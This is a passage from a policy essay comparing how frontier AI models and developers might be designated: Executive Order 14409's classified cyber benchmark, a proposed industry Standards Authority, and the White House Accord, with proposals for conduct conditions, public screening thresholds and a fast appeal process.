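The best reply to all three objections is to require good conduct as well as a high score. A lab would then have to slow down for a review before it could enjoy the prestige, and buyers who took the title as a sign of responsibility would be less mistaken. Hassabis's own vocabulary makes this easy. A *model* could be "Frontier-class" on its score alone, while a *developer* would become a "Frontier Lab" only if it also:

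- shared each Frontier-class model with the body a fixed number of days before release;
- published a model card;
- passed an outside security audit every year;
- reported serious incidents by a set deadline;
- had no unresolved finding of manipulated test results.

Keeping the two terms separate addresses the complaint that the world's most capable lab might lack the title. The register would still list its model as Frontier-class and show which condition the lab had not met. If several leading labs declined the conditions, though, the title would lose much of its prestige. The conditions therefore have to cost less than the title is worth, which for Alder is $60 million.

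Performance Track and the Voluntary Protection Programs also set conditions on conduct but enforced them weakly. EPA asked 45 facilities to leave Performance Track, 20 because they had not submitted reports and 25 because their management systems were inadequate. It removed none for breaking environmental law. In the Voluntary Protection Programs, a site kept its title unless an OSHA regional official acted. A standards body should instead suspend a lab's title automatically when the lab misses a deadline or fails an audit, and require a public decision to restore it.

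An industry body can enforce its rules more easily when a regulator backs it. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an American industry organisation that evaluates nuclear plants. The institute twice showed its assessments to the government's nuclear regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. They cite Joseph Rees, who credits the institute with reducing the risk of accidents. The nuclear industry has few firms and little competition, so the comparison overstates what such a body could do in AI.

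Conduct conditions would not stop Birch from holding its score down, because a mandatory scheme that attaches duties to the title gives it a reason to avoid both the title and the duties. The remedy is to tie the duties to the compute line and the fixed danger cut-off instead. Birch would then pay its $95 million with or without the title, and accepting the title would bring in $60 million. It would still want to look harmless on the danger tests, so outsiders should run them.

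### Signs that would show each effect

No study has yet measured how a prestige designation affects AI developers. Chemical plants and banks differ too much from AI labs for their experience to settle the question, but it does suggest what to look for.

| Possible effect | What would show it | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Prestige draws labs in | Labs that had refused outside testing before release apply for the title | The same labs' testing agreements a year earlier |
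| Leaving is costly | Holders stay when the duties increase, and those that leave lose customers or recruits | Similar labs that stay |
| Practice improves | Auditors find better security at labs that want the title | The same labs before they applied |
| Labs inflate scores | Scores cluster just above the cut-off, and those models do worse on held-out tests | Models far from the cut-off |
| Labs hold scores down | Scores cluster just below the cut-off once duties become mandatory, or labs postpone tests until after launch | Outsiders' scores for the same models at their strongest settings |
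| The race speeds up | Labs near the cut-off bring releases forward to meet a review date | Labs well above it |
| Buyers see a safety mark | Buyers rate a model as safer when they learn that its developer has the title | Buyers who see the same danger results without the title |
| The market splits | Investment and customers shift between labs with almost equal scores | The same labs' shares before the first award |

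Statistics alone will rarely settle these questions. Naylor and colleagues had 13 years of data on 70 banks, whereas eleven developers taking one test a quarter would produce 44 results a year, most of them far from the threshold. Individual cases will matter more, such as a lab whose records show nine unreported runs. The comparisons also need evidence of how labs behaved before the first award. Researchers have little time to collect it, since Hassabis told Axios in July 2026 that he hoped the body would be working by the end of the year.

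## Who writes the criteria, and who can see and contest them

The United States already has a scheme that designates AI models by testing them. President Trump created it on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The scheme covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that leads in mathematics or biology could still fall outside it.

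### Executive Order 14409

The order gave the Treasury, Homeland Security and the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense) 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for cyber capabilities and determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". It makes the three departments jointly responsible and gives the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) the final decision on one question. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) incorrectly describes the departments as a consortium led by the NSA.

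The departments also had to design a voluntary framework, under which a developer can:

- ask the government to determine whether a model still under development is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

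The 30 days therefore end when selected partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. If a developer opened its model to the government on 1 March, partners might receive it on 31 March and the public in May. An earlier draft set the period at 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

The order also states that the section does not authorise a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. The clause does not limit powers that officials have under other laws. The government used one of those powers the same month, when an export-control order froze Anthropic's strongest models. For this reason, Ropes & Gray called the scheme a voluntary framework with mandatory implications.

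### Does the NSA's director decide alone?

The NSA's director decides which models are covered. The director must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology assistant and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, but does not need their agreement. Some reports overstate this slightly by saying that the director decides alone. They also say that developers cannot appeal.

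The order also leaves unclear what the director decides. It tells the departments to "determine the threshold" for covered models and adds that the NSA's director shall make "such a determination". Read strictly, this lets the director set the threshold but does not specify who applies it to a particular model. Liu complains that one official both sets the standard and judges models against it, which is a natural reading of the order but not the only one.

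The second claim is right about the order, which contains no appeal procedure. The order also does not require the government to give reasons or publish its decisions. Officials may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a developer might learn why its model was covered, but only if officials choose to tell it. Under a closing clause that is standard in executive orders, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government, though developers keep their rights under other laws. By contrast, when MetLife fought its designation as systemically important, the law behind that designation entitled it to a written explanation, a hearing and review by a federal court.

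Mistakes do less harm while the framework is voluntary, since a developer that disagrees can decline to take part. But a developer whose model is wrongly covered may needlessly delay its partners' access. One whose model is wrongly left out may lose customers, because the order tells officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cyber tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate.

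The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* gives 1 August 2026 as the deadline for defining covered models. The administration reportedly finished the framework that month but kept it secret, and does not appear to have published it since. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the framework includes a review step that the order lacks.

### What needs to be secret

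Two good arguments support a classified test. Developers can train for a test they know, and an enemy may learn from a list of cyber tasks which attacks the government fears most or which of its systems are weak.

Both arguments are about the questions. They are weaker when applied to the rest of the scheme:

| What the government could withhold | Best reason to withhold it | Cost of withholding it |
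|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | Developers could train on them, and attackers could learn from them | Outsiders cannot find faulty questions |
| Cut-off | A developer could hold its score just below a known line | Developers cannot plan, and nobody can check that the line stayed the same |
| List of covered models | It shows attackers which models are worth stealing | Buyers and Congress cannot see whether similar models get similar treatment |
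| Reasons for a decision | They may reveal the questions | A developer cannot identify a mistake |

Developers can also gradually work out a secret cut-off. Suppose a developer can place versions of its model on its own 100-point scale of cyber ability. It asks the government whether a version at 50 is covered. If the answer is no, it asks about 75, and so on, halving the range each time. Seven answers are enough to locate the cut-off to within a point, because 2^7 is 128. Officials would probably notice a developer that asked seven times, and its scale would not match theirs exactly. But each answer would still reveal something about the cut-off, and large developers with many models would learn the most.

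Hiding a benchmark's questions makes its faults harder to find. OpenAI's reviewers judged more than a quarter of the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro to be broken, and they could find the faults because they could read the tasks. A classified benchmark may have just as many, with far fewer people able to notice them.

A public screening threshold would tell most developers whether they would be designated, while keeping the test questions secret. US export controls on advanced chips work in a similar way. The government publishes performance limits, so an exporter can tell whether it needs a licence, but officials can use classified intelligence to decide on the application. For AI, the government could publish a threshold score on an open cyber benchmark, along with the harness and budget, and run the classified test on every model that scores above it.

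Suppose developers release 30 notable models in a year, of which ten pass the public line and four are covered. The developers of the other 20 would know they were exempt without asking anyone. Six models would go through a classified test unnecessarily, because the public line has to be low enough to miss few dangerous models. Outsiders should run the public test, and the government should be able to require the classified test for a model below the line when it has evidence of an ability that the public test does not measure.

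Public screening would not help the ten developers above the threshold who want to contest the classified result. They need a reviewer with security clearance. A title meant to carry prestige also needs more openness than this, because people can't be impressed by a title that is kept secret.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Even unclassified criteria can escape public scrutiny, for instance if the leading companies write them. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to write criteria through a body tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relays reports that the body would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Nobody has said what the body could do to a company that broke its rules.

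Prothom Alo's *গুগল, ওপেনএআই ও অ্যানথ্রপিকের যৌথ এআই নিরাপত্তা সংস্থা গঠনের উদ্যোগ*, a Bengali account of the same reporting, adds that the body would turn the three companies' existing safety promises into specific, testable standards. The founders had not decided whether it would also test models. They had approached Sriram Krishnan, a former White House AI policy adviser, about becoming chief executive, and were also considering Arati Prabhakar, a former head of the White House science office.

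Hassabis had asked for federal oversight, and at first so did the three companies. Their proposal lost this oversight when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration, according to Stan. That removed the main check in the FINRA model, the SEC's approval of new rules. Without an equivalent, the three companies would be accountable to nobody outside the body for the benchmarks they chose.

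The authority was still best described as a plan in early December 2026, and its founders hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. A report in early October said that it had already launched, but the companies do not appear to have confirmed this. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), which reposts an Axios article of that week, reviewed the labs' recent steps towards regulation. It listed the White House accord but no standards body, and found no real enforcement. An omission from a news article is weak evidence, but a body that was already testing or certifying would have been an obvious item to include.

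### The case against letting incumbents write the rules

Regulatory capture happens when rules come to serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, made this charge against Dario Amodei's proposals for mandatory audits and risk assessments. According to Ya Libnan, he called the expenses "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and argued that the approach fails for the many small custom models that businesses use.

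His target was Amodei's plan for legislation, and only part of his criticism applies to the authority. A benchmark cut-off would exempt most small custom models because they would score below it. It would not exempt a business that had adapted a powerful open-weight model, since the adapted copy might score as high as the original. AI safety advocates reply that small, downloadable models can be dangerous because anyone can customise them and remove their guardrails. That is a good reason to test such models for danger, though not to let their largest competitors write the test.

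Some open-weight developers reject the idea of a gatekeeper. TechCentral reported that Tang Jie, founder of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, argues that security comes from broad access rather than technological barriers. If he is right, a body that delays releases for review makes defenders less safe. His argument is stronger for capabilities that help defenders find and fix software flaws than for those that help people make biological weapons, because defenses against such weapons can't be deployed as quickly as a software patch.

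Meta would have a more specific complaint, because the first round of assessments will probably leave it out even though it ranked above OpenAI on version 4.3 of the Artificial Analysis index in October. The founders could exclude it by choosing version 5.0 instead, and they could defend that choice on technical grounds. They could do this without acting in bad faith, because the companies that built the leading models naturally think the skills they worked on are the important ones.

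A useful safeguard is to choose the benchmarks and cut-off before anyone has the scores. If the scores are already public, the body can publish the alternatives it considered and list which developers would qualify under each. Readers could then see that version 5.0 excluded Meta and version 4.3 did not, and judge whether the reasons for preferring 5.0 were good enough.

Control over the criteria also depends on the board's voting rules. If a board has four independent members and three from the founding companies, the independent members have a majority, but the founders need to persuade only one of them to win a vote 4 to 3. If new criteria also needed the support of three of the four independent members, the founders would have to persuade three.

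Rival developers suffer when the criteria are unfairly strict, but customers may suffer when the danger tests are too easy. Three companies that all sell AI models share a reason to make those tests easy, and competition among them will not correct this. Consumer groups therefore have a good claim to seats on the board. Stan reports that Bill Gates called self-regulation insufficient for AI, and that Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, also criticised it.

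Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, agrees that companies need independent standard-setting and auditing but opposes a regulator under White House control. This is a fair objection to treating federal oversight as a complete remedy, because an administration could use its control of the criteria to favour some companies. Outsiders would find this especially hard to detect if the criteria were classified.

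### The founders' answers

In the founders' defense, they first asked for a body with federal oversight. Amodei has since gone further. In an essay on 30 November, he suggested that the government should have the authority to block training or releases, and wrote that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law". Companies that only wanted to escape supervision would be unlikely to ask for this, although those that wanted to burden smaller rivals might. In late November, Tam noted in *United States* that several bipartisan bills would require audits or testing before release, but that none had become law.

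The founders can also point out that they have the money and technical ability to test the most advanced models. According to Prothom Alo, people involved in the plan think the government's own testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, may lack both. But the founders could pay for independent testers without also writing the criteria.

They respond to the concern about exclusion by saying that developers left out at first could join later. That is reasonable for a pilot, but less so if the founders write permanent rules in the meantime, because a developer that joins in the second year has to accept decisions it had no vote on.

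### Antitrust law

US antitrust law forbids competing companies from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement on how to measure a model's cyber ability is usually easy to defend, because it helps buyers compare products. An agreement to delay releases is harder to defend, because it restricts what customers can buy. The authority might involve both kinds of agreement, and Hassabis wanted the body he proposed to be able to coordinate a slowdown.

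Standard-setting by itself can also break the law if companies use it against a rival. In 1980, American makers of steel electrical conduit recruited 230 people to join the National Fire Protection Association and vote against allowing plastic conduit in its electrical code. They won by 394 votes to 390. One of the steel companies was sued, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that it was not immune from antitrust liability, even though it had followed the association's voting rules. If the founders set a benchmark cut-off to keep Meta out, they might face a similar claim.

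Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that plaintiffs have already sued over AI companies' alleged coordination to "pace" development. By 3 November the antitrust risk was familiar enough that *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026) offered the labs a checklist. Close government supervision can reduce this risk, so the founders lost some protection when they lost the draft executive order. They could recover part of it if people with no stake in any developer set the cut-off, and if they kept release dates and prices out of their meetings.

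### Six companies by invitation

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 has no membership test. Executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI met Trump at the White House and signed a one-page document. Five of the six companies would have met a cut-off of 45 on the October version of the Artificial Analysis index. The sixth, Nvidia, was not among the eleven developers at even the lowest illustrative cut-off. Z.ai also reached 45 but did not sign.

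An invitation is quick and avoids the problems of measurement. The president can include a company because it matters in a way no benchmark measures, as Nvidia does through its chips. But a company left out has no score to dispute or rule to cite. It is also unclear whom the promises cover. According to Crowell & Moring, the accord purports to represent companies "training and deploying frontier models", without saying which models those are, and far more companies deploy such models than train them.

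Each signatory promised four layers of control: monitoring of its models during training and use, an internal team to check that the monitoring works, an independent external auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee both. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* explains that the document is not legally binding, carries no penalties, and does not name the auditors or set technical standards for what they must test. *Incumbent Advantage*, an article in an opinion newsletter, argues that every frontier lab already had such arrangements, and that the labs benefit most from a line suggesting that the measures may make sense as law "over time". If Congress followed the accord, six companies would have drafted a law that they already obeyed, while open-weight and mid-sized developers would have to set up the same arrangements from scratch.

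That prediction depends on what Congress does, and a law could set lighter duties for smaller developers. The newsletter's complaint that the accord had no deadlines is also out of date. At a meeting on 3 December, officials and companies agreed on dates, which CNA reported from a White House statement:

| Date | What the companies said they would do | Strength of the wording |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor | Agreed |
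| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for internal controls | Agreed |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls in place | Committed |
| 31 January 2027 | Have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | "Will aim" |

The dates show whether a company has hired an auditor, but not whether the auditor is any good, because each company can set its own terms. California may help. According to Crowell & Moring, the state enacted laws in October that create a process to validate AI auditors.

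The accord did not put any agency in charge. A White House task force has since set up a working group on it, under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. According to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*, the task force was established for 120 days at its first meeting on 15 October. If the period runs from that day, it ends on 12 February 2027, less than two weeks after the last deadline. If a company dismissed its auditor after that, someone other than the task force would have to detect it.

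### The three arrangements compared

| | Executive Order 14409 | Standards Authority (reported plan) | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | No; the benchmark is classified | Not yet | None for who is covered; the four layers of control are public |
| Reasons for including or excluding a developer | Not required | Not settled | None given |
| Deadlines | 60 days to build the scheme; none for deciding on a model | A hoped-for launch date | 31 December and 31 January |
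| Appeal | None in the order | Not settled | None |
| Independence | A government official decides after consulting other officials | Three developers are designing it | Each company's own board committee |
| Power to revise | NSA's director for the threshold | The founders, until they set up a board | The signatories, who meet regularly |

The order is the clearest about who has the final say on the threshold, and the accord has the firmest dates. The authority could still become the most open of the three, since its founders have not yet fixed its rules and have no classified information to protect. But none of the three gives a developer as much chance to contest its classification as the EU's AI Act, which lets a provider argue that its model should not be in the class and later ask for a reassessment.

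### How a developer could contest a decision

Any appeal has to be fast. If a review lasts 30 days and an appeal takes three months, the developer will have released its model or missed its launch before it gets an answer. A standards body could fit an appeal into 25 days:

1. **Day 0.** The body sends the developer a draft decision before announcing anything. It includes the score, the margin of error and the designation file, apart from any held-out questions.
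2. **Day 7.** The developer files its objection. It can argue that the body used the wrong version or harness, that some questions are faulty, that the score belongs to another organisation, or that the tester had a conflict of interest.
3. **Day 8.** The body appoints three reviewers. None of them works for the developer or a rival, and none took part in the first decision.
4. **Day 18.** A second laboratory finishes rerunning whatever part of the test is in dispute. The body has to reserve laboratory time for this in advance.
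5. **Day 25.** The reviewers decide and publish their reasons, leaving out anything that would reveal a held-out question.

The danger review should go ahead during the appeal, because a pause would reward developers for objecting. A developer should not receive a new title until the appeal is decided, but it should keep any title it already has unless the body has found that its score was false. The developer could pay a deposit and get it back if the objection was reasonable, even if the appeal failed. This would discourage a large company from contesting every result, though the deposit must be small enough for a start-up to afford.

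Suppose a lab called Cedar is wrongly left out and appeals. The test has 800 questions, and the title requires 424 right answers. Cedar has 415, which puts it in the undecided band. It argues that some questions have bad answer keys, and the reviewers agree to remove 30 questions. Cedar had received credit for only four of those, so it now has 411 right answers out of 770. With the same 5 per cent tolerance for mistakes, the title now requires 408, so Cedar gets it.

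The correction also affects Cedar's rival Dogwood, which had passed with 426. Of the answers marked right, 20 were to the faulty questions, perhaps because Dogwood's training data contained the incorrect keys. It now has 406 out of 770, two short of the new line. The body must rescore every developer, because otherwise only those that could afford an appeal would benefit from corrections. Dogwood should have a chance to respond, and should keep its title until the body has retested its best model at the next scheduled review.

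A wrongly included developer will usually want to escape the duties rather than the title. It might show that the body tested a version the developer had never offered to anyone, or that the score depended on a tool that no customer or attacker could obtain. Reviewers should be more cautious here, because removing the duties from a dangerous model does more harm than leaving them on a safe one for another month. The developer should therefore have to show that its model is below the danger cut-off by more than the margin of error.

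When a benchmark is classified, the developer cannot inspect the questions, but someone independent of the NSA still can. The federally funded research centres that Liu suggested as assessors could supply security-cleared reviewers to check the questions for faults on the developer's behalf and rerun the test. The developer would receive an unclassified summary giving the general type of task, the number of attempts, the harness and how far the score was from the threshold. If a reviewer disagreed with the NSA's director, the director could still have the final say, but should have to explain the decision in writing to the other officials named in the order and to the congressional committees that oversee intelligence.

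Some complaints are about the criteria rather than a score. Meta might accept that it scored 49.7 and still object to the choice of test. Reviewers who can only recheck results can't resolve that objection, so the body should publish proposed criteria at least 30 days before adopting them and answer the main objections in writing. Anyone should be able to comment, including consumer groups and open-weight developers with no model near the threshold. If the body ignores a serious objection, a government supervisor should be able to send the criteria back, as the SEC can with FINRA's rules. The Standards Authority has no such supervisor, so a developer that lost a dispute there could only refuse to take part or bring an antitrust suit.
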